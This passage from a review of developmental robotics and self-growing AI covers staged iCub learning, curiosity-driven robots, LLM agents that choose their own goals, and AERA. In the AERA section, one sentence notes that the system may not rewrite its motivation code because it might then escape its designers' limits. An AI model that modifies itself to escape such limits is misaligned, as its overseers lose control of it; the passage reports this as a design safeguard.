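| Guided reaching | 60 | 60 | Good control of gaze |
| Moving at the waist to reach objects | 120 | 20 | Good control of gaze, with the arms not learning at the same time |
| Touching objects repeatedly | 140 | – | No further joint |
| Pointing at objects out of reach | 160 | – | No further joint |
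| Playing with objects | 170 | 40 | No further joint |
| Stacking objects | 210 | – | No further joint |

The session ended after 230 minutes. The first arm stages, which took about another half-hour, were run in a simulator because blind swiping could have damaged the robot. They began with ten minutes of babbling inside a simulated womb, where the robot had touch and a sense of its arm's position but no vision.

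By the end, the hand came within a centimetre of its target, close enough to grasp objects six to eight centimetres wide. Reaching was slow. In one recorded attempt, the target appeared at about four seconds and the eyes found it at six. The robot turned at the waist between 31 and 35 seconds, started to move its arm at 65 and reached the target at 71.

The pointing was a by-product of failed reaches. When an object was too far away even after the robot had leaned forward, the arm still extended towards it, and to an observer this looked like pointing.

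*From Saccades to Grasping* (Law, Shaw and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar run that took 170 minutes. The experimenter chose when to lift the limits by watching the robot and checking how full its maps were, although the program could have lifted them automatically. In the longer run, thresholds on the robot's progress triggered the changes, but the team had set those thresholds from previous experiments. Both runs therefore benefited from people's prior knowledge of roughly when the robot would be ready.

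### What the schema memory added

The maps can tell the robot how to reach a place, but they cannot represent a sequence such as picking something up, moving it and letting go. Interest in a familiar object also fades from the maps, after which the robot would treat the object as new. Law and colleagues therefore added a long-term memory of schemas in Drescher's format of context, action and result. In one session, they showed the robot a green object, and it created these schemas in under four minutes:

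| Time (min:sec) | What the new schema predicts |
|---|---|
| 0:18 | Reaching to the green object's position leads to a touch |
| 0:50 | The same for an object of any colour in any position |
| 1:56 | Grasping while touching the green object leads to holding it |
| 2:01 | The same for an object of any colour in any position |
| 2:19 | Reaching to another place while holding the object moves it there |
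| 2:36 | The same for any two places |
| 3:42 | Letting go ends the holding |

The order of the robot's actions depended on their excitation and on how closely new sensations resembled remembered ones. After many touches, the excitation of reaching had fallen. The feel of the object resembled the remembered feel of the robot's hand closing on itself, so grasping became the action with the highest excitation. Later the robot tried its button-pressing action with the object still in its hand. Nothing happened, so it stored no schema, but Law and colleagues saw the combination as a possible beginning of tool use.

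Like Drescher's program, the robot can link schemas. After learning to touch and grasp, it can plan to fetch an object from anywhere within reach.

The iCub created a schema after a single event and then tested it by repeating the action, whereas Drescher's program needed at least eight successes before it created one. But the iCub had much more built in. Its vision system reported an object's colour and position, its maps already enabled it to reach, and its designers had programmed the grasping and pressing. They had also set the requirements for generalising to a minimum, so after touching one green object, the robot concluded that it could touch objects of any colour. That conclusion happened to be right, but a robot that generalises so readily will also draw wrong ones.

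### Stages that supply the next stage

*Staged Development of Robot Skills* (Ugur, Nagai and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. The robot's development starts at a later point in infancy than the iCub experiment and ends with the robot imitating people. From the start, the robot can detect objects and bring its hand to them, which the iCub had to learn, and its hand closes by reflex when something touches the palm.

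1. In the first stage, the robot has a single action, a four-second swipe at an object. The swipe has five settings: where it starts, where it aims, where it ends, and when the hand closes and opens. The designers fix the start and let the robot vary the aim by up to ten centimetres, while the reflex decides when the hand closes. The program then groups the swipes that felt alike, which separates behaviours such as pushing and grasping.
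2. In the second stage, the robot tries these behaviours on objects of different shapes and sizes. It learns which objects each behaviour works on and what will change as a result. The designers now also let it vary where the movement ends.
3. In the third stage, a person demonstrates a task. The robot breaks the object's path into intermediate goals and looks for behaviours that achieve each one.

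The third stage also depends on the teacher. If a person simply slides a rod into a ring, the robot may interpret this as a push and knock the ring away. The robot can pick out the intermediate goals and succeed if the person exaggerates the movement and pauses, as parents do for infants.

Here each stage uses what the previous one produced. The robot cannot learn what a grasp does to a cup until it can grasp, and it cannot plan an imitation until it can predict such effects. This is close to Piaget's idea that each stage is a precondition of the next, but Ugur and colleagues decided where the stages begin and end. For simplicity, they also kept earlier skills fixed while the robot learned new ones, whereas Piaget's infant keeps changing old schemas.

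### Scheduled and emergent stages

As with Drescher's program, a human-like sequence is weak evidence about development if the designers built it in. Braud, Giagkos and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Multi-Modal Object Perception and Recognition*, took an iCub through ten stages in which its vision gradually improved. They also set the mix of arm movements. All were reflexes in the first stage, while in the second, 60% were reflexes, 30% were reaches with a locked elbow and 10% were aimed at something the robot saw. From the sixth stage onwards, all were visually aimed. The researchers therefore built in the change from reflexes to deliberate reaching, although how well the robot reached still depended on what it had learned.

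Other sequences appear without a schedule. In an earlier Aberystwyth experiment, a camera eye with no imposed limits learned to centre objects in its view. At first it wandered, in one case making 15 movements before it found the target. Later it moved to a nearby position it already knew and continued from there. Direct, single movements did not appear in the first 18 moves, but they eventually replaced the other two patterns.

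The iCub's eyes and neck provide a better example, because learning to control the head depends on learning to control the eyes. A reflex keeps the robot's eyes on a target while its head turns, so the image hardly changes. The robot has to work out what the head did from how far the eyes moved, which requires a map of what eye movements mean. When Law and colleagues left the head free from the start, the robot still failed to learn correct head movements until its eye map was partly complete. Shaw and Lee, in *Emergence of stages for the development of body schemas*, conclude that designers may not need to enforce such stages explicitly.

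Speech may develop in a similar order. Infants use the jaw more than other parts of the vocal tract in their early sounds. *Emergent Jaw Predominance in Vocal Development through Stochastic Optimization* (2020) describes experiments in which a program searched for movements that would produce a target sound. The part it used first depended on the sound but was usually the jaw, although nobody had programmed it to begin there.

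The Aberystwyth group also tried to reproduce a less obvious detail of infant development than the order in which skills appear. In 1984 the psychologist Claes von Hofsten reported on reaching in infants aged one to 19 weeks. Successful reaches declined at week seven and then increased again, according to Aberystwyth University's *The Developing iCub*. The group built a model in which the excitation of different subsystems drives reaching, and ran it on the iCub for a 2015 competition, where it came second. *Babybot Challenge* (2015) reports a slight dip in the amount of reaching, a few weeks later than in infants, and inconclusive data on how the robot held its hand.

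The dip modestly supports the model. It is harder to reproduce than "eyes before arms", but the team knew the infant data and used the infant literature to help design the robot's limits. The wrong timing also suggests that the model is missing something about what causes the decline.

### Do the limits speed up learning?

Law and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the iCub's head. They ran seven one-hour sessions and freed the head to move at a different time in each, with the times spaced ten minutes apart. The robot learned the most links between head movements and vision when the head was freed 10 to 20 minutes after the eyes started learning. Freeing it earlier made the eyes and head learn in parallel and slow each other down, while freeing it later let the head learn correct movements immediately but left it less time to learn.

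In this case, a short delay helped and a long one was harmful. However, the measure was the number of links, not how accurately the robot could look at things, and seven sessions are too few to identify the best moment precisely.

The same limit held the robot back in poorer surroundings. Law and colleagues repeated the test with a single, stationary target straight ahead. The eyes could not move far without losing sight of it, and their map stopped growing at about 50% coverage. Once the head could turn, the target appeared in new parts of the view, and coverage rose to about 80% and was still growing. Waiting for the eyes to become fully competent before letting the head move would have been a mistake, because the eyes could not improve much further without the head's movements.

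The team compared three ways for the robot to learn to reach. In the first, the robot started with arm positions from its earlier stages, looked at its hand in each and made small movements in several directions. In the second, it did this only at positions it happened to pass through while trying to reach. In the third, it learned only from its reaches. After learning for the same amount of time with each method, the robot reached for 24 targets.

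| Method | Average path of the hand, compared with a straight line |
|---|---|
| Positions from earlier stages, and looking at the hand | 107.5% |
| Looking at the hand only | 149.5% |
| Neither | 179.5% |

The first method has a large advantage, which the team's records help to explain. After ten minutes, the robot with earlier positions had learned roughly 300 movements, about 8.4 in each of 36 arm fields. Without them, it had learned slightly more, roughly 350, but in a smaller part of its reach, with about 15.9 in each of 22 fields. The earlier babbling had tended to carry the arm to its extremes, so the earlier positions were well spread out.

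This shows that experience can improve later learning, but not that the robot had to go through a stage to gain that improvement. A designer could perhaps get much of the same benefit by having the robot practise in widely separated positions. The first method also relied on earlier babbling, which itself takes time.

The biggest difference was in memory. A simulated robot with stages and generalisation created 227 schemas to touch any object within reach and point at those beyond it. Without stages, it created 19,244, about 85 times as many, because every combination of events could become a schema. With stages but no generalisation, it created 347. Stages therefore address the growth in memory that was a problem for Drescher's program, though a smaller memory does not necessarily mean that the robot learned faster or reached better.

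Results from other groups are also mixed. In 2002 Max Lungarella and Luc Berthouze found that a small humanoid robot learning to swing explored its movements more efficiently if it began with some joints frozen. In a second study, in 2004, they disturbed the swinging and found that the robot had to alternate between freezing and freeing its joints to perform best, rather than freezing and then freeing them once. Removing limits in a fixed sequence is therefore not always best. Ugur and colleagues also mention that a simulated humanoid, which Savastano and Nolfi trained to reach and grasp, developed differently under different maturational limits.

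The comparisons support using limits as a practical aid when one skill supplies information that another needs. They do not show that the human order is best for a robot. The Aberystwyth tests varied when a limit ended and what the robot carried over, but did not include orders such as learning to use the arms fully before the eyes.

### A simulated infant that grows

Locking a joint is a crude imitation of a growing body. López, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model*, describe a simulated infant whose body can have any age from birth to 24 months. The original MIMo was always 18 months old. The new version changes four things:

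- Size follows curves that the team fitted to measurements of real children.
- Strength increases with the volume of each body part.
- Vision becomes sharper with age.
- Signals to and from the simulated brain can arrive late, by an amount that the experimenter chooses.

MIMo's visual acuity, *a*, is the finest pattern it can see at its age, measured in stripes per degree of view. A pattern with *f* stripes per degree keeps a fraction 1 − *f*/*a* of its contrast, and anything finer than *a* disappears. With an acuity of four, a pattern of two stripes per degree would keep half its contrast.

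MIMo's height and head circumference stay within one standard deviation of the World Health Organization's figures for real infants. Its strength is less realistic. When the experimenters fully activated the relevant muscles, MIMo raised its head and its leg at a younger age than babies do. López and colleagues point out that babies, unlike MIMo, also have to learn these movements.

They also tested how sensory delays affect learning. MIMo learned to touch a target in front of it with delays of zero, 50 or 200 milliseconds. It succeeded in every case, but it learned more slowly with longer delays, and its hand followed a shaky path with the longest. The delays brought no benefit, but each stayed the same throughout a run, so the experiment does not test whether a learner benefits from starting with slow signals and then getting faster ones.

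At present, the experimenter sets MIMo's age at the start of an experiment. To test constraint lifting directly, researchers could let one MIMo grow while it learns, give a second the body and senses of a two-year-old from the beginning, and give both the same amount of practice. A third could go through the same changes in a different order, which would separate the benefit of having limits from the benefit of lifting them in the order human infants do. Shared tests for this kind of comparison are beginning to appear. ICDL's *BabyBench Competition* (2025) supplied MIMo, its surroundings and a set of measures, and invited researchers to write learning programs that would take it through milestones of infancy.

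## Robots whose stages come from curiosity

The Aberystwyth robots entered a new stage when a limit was lifted, either by a person or automatically at a preset threshold. Other researchers used no such schedule. They let a robot choose what to practise and rewarded it for learning progress, measured as a fall in its prediction errors. When the robot stopped learning from an activity, it no longer earned a reward for it and turned to something else.

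Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, call their version of this idea Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. They object to sequences made by hand because a robot that learns throughout its life may face thousands of tasks, and a designer would have to invent easier versions of each one. Designers also often misjudge which tasks will be easy for a robot.

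### How the robot measures its progress

At each step, the robot does the following:

1. Predict. For a possible action, it finds the most similar experience in its memory and expects the same result.
2. Measure the error. After acting, it squares the difference between what it predicted and what its sensors report.
3. Split. At first, all its experience belongs to one region. When a region holds more than about 250 experiences, the program cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or movement setting. It chooses the cut that makes the results within each half as similar as possible.
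4. Compare. Each region keeps its own list of errors, from which the program calculates learning progress.
5. Choose. The robot takes the action whose region shows the most progress. A set share of its actions, typically 35%, are random, so it also samples regions it would otherwise ignore.

The formula for learning progress in a region is:

LP = Ē(t − τ) − Ē(t)

Ē(t) is the region's average error over about its last 25 predictions. Ē(t − τ) is the same average τ predictions earlier, and τ is typically 15. Only predictions in that region count, so the robot can leave an activity and resume the measurement later.

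Suppose that a robot can watch static on a television, look at a blank wall or bat at a hanging toy. With invented numbers, its average errors might be:

| Activity | Earlier error | Error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Looking at the wall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Batting at the toy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The robot chooses to bat the toy because that is the only activity in which its predictions are improving. If its prediction error for batting later levels off at 0.15, progress there also drops to zero. The robot then moves to any activity whose errors have started to fall, which it can discover through random actions.

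A robot that sought large prediction errors would keep watching the static, because static never becomes predictable. Such a robot can also endanger itself. Oudeyer and his co-authors point out that it might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

The regions also keep the robot from mistaking a change of activity for learning. If it compared its current error with its error on whatever it had been doing a moment before, turning from the static to the wall would look like progress of 0.8, although it had learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues warned in *The Playground Experiment* (2004) that such a robot would get stuck alternating between the two.

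The group first tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot and a toy that responded to the pitch of the robot's sounds. One range of pitches made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance between them was easy to predict. In a second range, the toy stood still, and the distance depended on how the robot moved. In a third, the toy moved at random. After about 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on the first range, then on the second, and it rarely used the third, which it could not learn to predict.

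Across 100 repeats, the curious robot learned to predict the harder range about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. But in the run the researchers plotted, the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions, while the curious one was still busy with the easy range.

### The Playground experiment

For a more realistic test, the researchers put a Sony AIBO, a dog-shaped robot, on a baby's play mat with one toy suited to biting and another to hitting. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, crouch and bite, or strike with a leg. Three on/off sensors detected whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. The robot started with no information about how its movements and sensors were related. For instance, it had to learn that a hit registers only when it is looking at the toy, because the sensor is on its head.

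Each action took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the next one. Oudeyer and colleagues describe one run in detail, in which the robot's activities came in this order:

1. Random movements, which seldom had any effect on the toys.
2. Looking around, without biting or hitting.
3. Biting in all directions.
4. Hitting in all directions.
5. Looking at the area around one toy, as the toy moved in and out of view.
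6. Biting the toy that it could bite, often successfully.
7. Hitting the toy that it could hit, often successfully.

A run on the real robot could take nearly a day. To collect statistics, the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model to predict their results and ran the experiment 200 times in the model.

| What happened | Share of the 200 runs |
|---|---|
| The robot focused first on looking, and it bit and hit in all directions before aiming each action at the right toy | 34% |
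| It had a period of repeated successful biting | 100% |
| It had a period of repeated successful hitting | 78% |

In the first row, biting and hitting can come in either order. If looking doesn't have to come first, most runs fit the pattern, and in a large majority the robot focused on biting before hitting. But in one run hitting came first, and in another the robot was hitting the right toy before it had focused on anything else.

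The researchers considered 34% high, given how many sequences were possible. They did not report how often the same order would appear with a different reward, so it is hard to tell how much learning progress contributed to the order. The result also falls far short of Piaget's requirement that nobody skip a stage, since two-thirds of the runs departed from the full sequence.

A later version added the ability to make sounds and a second robot, the "teacher", which repeated any sound the learner made while looking at it. Oudeyer and Smith (2016) report in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* that the learner typically explored the toys first and then turned to making sounds at the teacher, though some runs reversed stages. The learner had no special drive to communicate. It made sounds at the teacher because it could learn to predict the replies. This makes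 it plausible that a general curiosity contributes to infants' vocal play, although the designers had guaranteed that the teacher would answer.

### Vocal stages

Infants' sounds develop in a rough order. In the first three months they squeal and growl, and from three to seven months they make vowel-like sounds. They start babbling in syllables at about seven months, and at about ten months the language around them begins to influence their sounds. Earlier computer models of this process had a programmed switch between exploring and imitating. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* (Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2014) describes a model that uses curiosity instead of a programmed switch.

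The learner controls a simulated vocal tract with nine settings, including jaw height, tongue position and air pressure. Each vocalisation lasts 0.8 seconds and consists of two commands that each specify all nine settings, so the learner chooses 18 numbers. It then receives the sound's loudness and two resonant frequencies, measured at two moments.

The AIBO was rewarded for better predictions, but this learner sets itself target sounds and tries to get better at making them. Its competence on each attempt is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between the target and the sound it made. A perfect attempt scores 1, and an attempt at a distance of 1 scores about 0.37. The learner favours the kinds of target on which its scores have been rising.

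The researchers ran the program nine times, with 240,000 vocalisations per run. The table shows what the learner produced in a run with especially clear stages.

| Vocalisations | Silent | Sound at one of the two moments | Sound at both moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 30,000 | 45% | 37% | 17% |
| About 30,000 to 150,000 | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| About 150,000 to 240,000 | 2% | 17% | 82% |

Seven of the nine runs began with a similar mixture of silence and sound at one moment. In seven runs, the second stage was mainly sound at one moment, while the other two had already reached sound at both moments. Seven runs had a third stage, which was dominated by sound at both moments in four of them and by the mixture typical of the first stage in two. The program can forget sounds it has learned and explore them again, which may explain some of this variation. The researchers also drew the boundaries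 between stages by eye.

Part of the order comes from the setup of the vocal tract. Its resting position is silent, so the learner was bound to start with a lot of silence. Silence also never varies, whereas a vocalisation with sound at both moments can vary in all six numbers that represent what the learner hears. The sequence therefore runs from targets with little to learn to targets with a lot.

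In a more informative experiment, on imitation, Moulin-Frier and colleagues let the learner choose between pursuing its own targets and imitating two adult sounds. At first it mostly explored alone, because the adult sounds were too far from anything it could produce for imitation to bring progress. Once it had a wider range of sounds, imitation brought progress and it used both methods about equally. When it could reproduce the adult sounds well, it went back to exploring more. Learners that heard different adults sounded alike early on and different later, as babies do.

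Nothing in the program specified when imitation should begin. The explanation also predicts that sounds easier to make than syllables, such as growls, should influence babies at a younger age, which psychologists could test. But the model treats adult sounds as directly imitable, while real babies must imitate them with a vocal tract that differs from an adult's in size and shape.

### Stages as a regularity to explain

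Oudeyer and Smith warn that an orderly sequence like the AIBO's can easily be mistaken for maturation, an internal timetable of growth. In their account, the order depends on the learner's body, its surroundings and what it already knows. They call an activity that currently brings learning progress a "progress niche". A rattle is a progress niche for a four-month-old, but an older baby can predict everything the rattle does and loses interest.

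Children would then go through roughly the same sequence because their similar bodies and surroundings make similar things learnable next. On this view, Piaget's stages are a pattern that needs explaining, and an engineer who programs them into a machine copies the result of development without its cause.

Piaget also rejected the idea that stages unfold from an inborn plan, so curiosity is partly a mechanism for something he already believed. Unlike his theory, though, the curiosity account allows the order of stages to change. If stages depend on what is learnable next, changing the surroundings should change the sequence. That fits Dasen's comparison of hunting and farming communities, whose children were ahead in different concepts. It also weakens Serov's case for starting every machine at the sensorimotor stage, since a machine with different senses and data might make its fastest early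 progress on other skills.

However, Piaget's stages are changes in how a child reasons, whereas the AIBO's are changes in what it practised. The robot made its last prediction in the same way as its first, by looking up a similar experience. Oudeyer and colleagues interpret biting in all directions as assimilation and biting the right toy as accommodation, but they also say that the system is not a model of human development.

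Stage-like behaviour can also emerge when an agent is rewarded for prediction error rather than learning progress. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) describes a neural-network agent that sought out events it predicted badly. It learned how its own motion changed what it saw and how to find and interact with objects, with new abilities appearing at distinct milestones. Rewarding error can evidently work when most of what surprises the agent is learnable.

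Evidence from people is compatible with the theory but doesn't settle it. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) cites a study in which 17-month-olds paid more attention to learnable patterns in an artificial language than to unlearnable ones. In another, infants preferred sequences of intermediate complexity, but a simple preference for moderate novelty would also explain that result. Oudeyer suggests that novelty or surprise might guide attention from moment to moment, while learning progress guides the choice of activities over longer periods. He considers studying curiosity over months perhaps the hardest and most important challenge in the field.

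### What the designer still decides

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that in curiosity methods, an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress. In the Playground experiment, the designers also chose the sensors, the movements and the toys, which probably influenced the order of the stages. Looking around has two settings, biting at a chosen place has three and hitting has four, and the robot usually focused on them in that order. Hitting might well have come first if it had been the simplest movement.

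One reply is that infants don't choose their senses or muscles, or probably what they find rewarding. Oudeyer cites simulations in which rewards for exploring evolved because they helped individuals reproduce. He also notes that neural networks can learn on their own the categories in which an agent sets its goals. These are good answers to anyone who expects a mind to start from nothing, but they also mean that the order of the stages is only as natural as the robot's body and surroundings.

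A more serious problem is that few experiments reach abstract skills. The AIBO's runs ended with biting and hitting, and the vocal learner's runs ended with something like syllables. The AIBO also never had to plan, because it considered only the progress it expected from its next action.

In 2017 Sébastien Forestier and colleagues showed that curiosity can produce a longer chain of skills. They placed a humanoid robot in front of a joystick that moved a toy crane, which could push a ball that the robot could not reach. A robot rewarded only for moving the ball would learn almost nothing, because random arm movements rarely touch the joystick and even more rarely move the ball.

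The researchers instead let the robot set goals for its hand and for each object, and spend most of its time on the goals where it made the most progress. It also learned from accidents. If it knocked the joystick while trying to move its hand to the right, it remembered how to move the joystick. In a few hours it progressed from moving its hand to moving the joystick, then the crane and the ball. Each skill made the next one learnable, and nobody had planned the order. These skills are all physical, though, and none comes close to conservation or reasoning about possibilities.

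*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) extends the approach to language. Ten robots trained on a third of the possible combinations of goals, then succeeded on 85.1% of those they had not practised. Robots without curiosity eventually generalised about as well, but took much longer.

### Agents that set goals in words

Agents built on language models start with a large stock of abstract ideas, so they don't have to build them up slowly from movement. They can also write their own goals as sentences. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) accepts requests from users but decides for itself which task to attempt. Its goals are still limited by its software and its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developers, even if the only instruction is to maximise its long-term creative impact. The designer now influences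 the agent through the wording of these instructions rather than the choice of sensors.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gave agents no task. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and o3. Each agent had a lasting memory, could send messages to an operator, and started again after each response. The study reports spontaneous "meta-cognitive" patterns, in which agents thought about their own thinking. But the prompt told them that they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so the exploration was not spontaneous.

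*Is this machine playing?* uses a better test, placing agents in a world created after their models were trained and observing whether they play without being prompted. It then gives them new goals and edits their written memories, which can show whether the notes they made while playing help them later.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that AI agents for scientific discovery should eventually formulate the problems they work on. Such systems already set some of their own subgoals, such as which candidate solution to inspect next, but people generally supply the problem.

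It also discusses a language-model agent that had no external reward and stored its hypotheses about its surroundings in ordinary sentences. Rewarding prediction error worked best, and rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. The AIBO compared averages of about 25 predictions, taken 15 predictions apart, so it needed roughly 40 similar attempts for one full reading. This is a weakness of the measure, because an agent that tries each new idea only a few times will not have that many.

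Learning progress also requires a learner that changes. An agent with fixed weights can change only its notes, so if those notes are poor, it could choose new goals indefinitely without getting better at any of them.

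## General AI designs meant to grow

Drescher's program and the curious robots acquired skills typical of infancy. Other researchers have planned complete general AI systems that would start with very little and grow the rest. Such a plan has to specify what the system starts with and what makes it grow, and only a working program can show whether it does grow.

### Serov's 0-architecture

Serov argues that "static" designs cannot reach human-level thought. He calls the starting state of his own agent the "0-architecture", which is the control system at the moment the senses switch on. It has five components.

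| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perceptual | Supplies data about the surroundings |
| Motor | Controls the body and passes information between the other components |
| Intelligent | Creates, changes and stores mental models |
| Emotional | Rates how strong a need is and how likely the agent is to satisfy it |
| Volitional | Sets goals, allocates energy and coordinates the rest |

Each component has a kernel that can add elements to it and change how they are connected. At first the intelligent component holds no knowledge of the world, so the agent depends on survival reflexes that bypass it. A signal from the perceptual component can go straight to the motor component and make the agent pull away from a threat. It can also produce a negative emotional reaction, which may make the agent cry out.

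These reflexes would keep the agent alive without teaching it anything. Serov therefore adds the orienting reflex, with which people and animals respond to something new or unexpected. Their pupils widen, their muscles tense and they breathe faster. In the agent, the reflex fires when no internal model accounts for a stimulus. Suppose that a robot hears a bell for the first time:

1. The perceptual component sends the signal to three units: an activation unit, a simulator and a comparator.
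2. The simulator tries to produce a model of the sound. The robot has never heard a bell, so there is no model, and the comparator has nothing to compare with the signal.
3. Nothing holds back the activation unit, and it sets off the orienting reflex.
4. The reflex changes how the senses operate and makes the simulator analyse the sound in more detail, including whether it matters to the robot.
5. If the sound matters, the agent creates a new schema for it or links it to an existing one, such as pulling away.

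The next time the bell rings, the simulator has a model that matches, so it holds back the activation unit and the robot does not react. If a bell with a different pitch rings, the comparator detects the mismatch and the reflex fires again.

This is a sensible account of how an agent could notice what is new and get used to what is familiar. But the simulator has the difficult task of building a model of the bell from raw sound. To do that, it needs a way to divide the sound into features, which is the problem Serov accuses other designers of avoiding. The paper also gives no rule for deciding that a stimulus matters. The reflex's trigger is unclear too, since it is the absence of a certain signal in one passage and the presence of that signal in another.

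Serov offers a test for when the agent's behaviour counts as purposeful. The agent must have symbols for what it perceives and for what it can do, realise that it can use the symbols for actions, and be able to get from a need to an action and from perceptions to actions and back. Nobody has applied the test, because neither the 2026 paper nor the 2022 version reports an experiment. The 2026 paper's section on simulating the first period after birth discusses sensation and perception in general terms and contains no results.

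The five components also stay fixed, since the paper describes no way for an agent to acquire a sixth or merge two of them.

This design begins at Piaget's sensorimotor stage and uses his schemas as its units of knowledge. In the 2022 version, each component builds its own schemas, which later combine into schemas for whole behaviours. The mechanism for growth, however, comes from physiological research on the orienting reflex. The design does not explain how an agent would leave the sensorimotor stage or why it would come to understand conservation. Serov's argument depends on the qualitative changes between Piaget's stages, which the design leaves out.

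### AERA

Thórisson's alternative to building AI by hand is much further along, because his group has run it as a system called AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture). "Autocatalytic" means that its components produce new components, and "endogenous" that its behaviour comes from its own goals and knowledge. "Reflective" means that it can examine its own structure and rewrite parts of it.

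In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) describe a system, AERA, that starts from code they call a "seed". The seed contains a few goals, a little knowledge about the task and some hand-written models that AERA uses to recognise when it has met a goal. The researchers accept that no system can build itself entirely from scratch. AERA cannot rewrite the part that manages its motivations, since it might then escape the limits its designers set.

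In AERA, learning, planning and attention all come from a large number of small programs called models, rather than from separate modules. Each model is about as large as one of Soar's rules. The system can run the same model forwards to predict what will follow from what it observes, or backwards from a goal to work out what has to happen first.

Suppose that an AERA agent is watching one person ask another to move a cube, and that the words "thank you" count as success:

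1. The agent records what it observes as facts. Each has a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a time interval in which it is supposed to hold.
2. The first person says "thank you". The agent did not expect this, and surprise is the only thing that makes it learn.
3. It creates new models that connect the "thank you" with what came before. One might connect it with the cube's arrival at the spot where the person pointed, and another with a movement of that person's head.
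4. Each model predicts the next "thank you". Other small programs keep track of the results and raise or lower the agent's confidence in the model.
5. The agent discards the models that do badly, in this case probably the one about the head.
6. When its own turn comes, the agent runs the surviving model backwards. To earn a "thank you", it has to get the cube to that spot, and to do that it first has to pick the cube up.

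AERA always has more predictions and goals to work on than the computer has time for, so it ranks them by expected value and postpones or drops the lowest-ranked ones. As its models improve, the ranking improves too, and AERA spends its time on more useful things.

### Learning to give an interview

In *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (2014), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues describe two experiments in which an AERA agent called S1 learned to take part in a mock television interview. Two people talked through something like a video call, in which each saw the other as an animated figure across a desk with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones recorded their speech. S1 observed the interaction and then took the place of one of them. It had to be able to play both the interviewer and the interviewee.

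In the first experiment, only the interviewer spoke, asking the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres. S1's seed contained four commands (move the hand, grab, release and point) and models of what each command does. It also listed the kinds of information S1 would receive, such as an object's colour and which role a person was playing. In the second experiment, both people talked about how to recycle things such as glass bottles and aluminium cans.

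| | Moving objects | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | About a dozen words | 100 words |
| Time S1 spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Length of the analysed performance | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Mistakes by S1 | None | None |

Without being given a grammar, S1 learned to say "take a blue cube", wait until the other person had done so, and then add "and put it there" while pointing. It learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture. It interpreted "it" as the object involved in its most valuable current goal, which was the right object in these conversations. In the second experiment, it also learned to take turns slightly more slowly than people usually do, to give suitable answers to questions, and to interrupt when the interview was running out of time.

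This was an impressive result for its time. The conference gave the paper a prize, and Reykjavik University's *Virtual robot takes television interview* announced S1 as the first automatic system to learn a complex task by observation, without instruction. S1's seed did specify the goals of each role, such as the interviewer's goal of getting the other person to speak, so the university went too far when it also wrote that S1 had no prior information about how to do the job.

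The perfect score is less informative than it looks. The team tested S1 only after it had watched long enough to predict all the major types of event correctly. In the test, S1 performed with one of the people it had watched, on the same subject. The people made few mistakes, but the speech recogniser made many, so the team filtered its output to let through only the 100 expected words. Nivel and colleagues report no score for questions unlike those S1 had heard, so it is hard to judge how far S1 could go beyond its examples.

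The time S1 spent watching is also a concern. The second experiment had roughly eight times as many words as the first but took 480 times as long. Its sentences were also longer and more varied, so the two experiments cannot show how the time would grow with vocabulary alone. But a system that needs 20 hours to learn 100 words would have to become much more efficient before it could learn a language. Nivel and colleagues also acknowledge that S1 had trouble with anything it could not observe directly, such as hidden causes, because only surprising observations triggered learning.

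S1 is an awkward case for Serov because it learned to talk about objects without learning to reach for them. Its seed already contained the effects of moving and grabbing. A follower of Piaget could correctly answer that the programmers had supplied the results of the sensorimotor stage, but this suggests that a designer can supply them, at least for a task this narrow.

Piaget contributes little to AERA beyond the word "constructivist". The system has no stages, and Nivel and colleagues say they do not aim to mimic the human mind. Johnston includes AERA in his review of Piaget-inspired AI, and AERA's models do resemble schemas that change when they fail. But an engineer could have reached the same design without reading Piaget, by working from the requirements the group lists, such as continuous learning with limited time and memory. AERA is therefore a better test of Thórisson's claim that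 software should build itself than of any claim about child development.

The group has continued to develop AERA and released it as open-source software, but no other laboratory appears to have repeated the interview experiment. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the 2013 design among early attempts at machines that modify themselves within limits. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a system of rules that rewrite other rules and notes that it has much in common with AERA, since both systems predict, measure the error and revise themselves locally. *ActPC-Chem* does not adopt AERA, because AERA's ways of representing rules and directing attention do not always suit the new system's mathematics.

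### Goertzel and Bugaj's four stages

*ActPC-Chem* is a proposal for Hyperon, a software platform for general AI led by the researcher Ben Goertzel. In 2007, Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj published *Stages of Cognitive Development*, a theory of stages that used his earlier system, Novamente, as its example. They started from the view that a general AI needs the right structures in its first version but also has to develop, and they wanted to describe that development from the inside.

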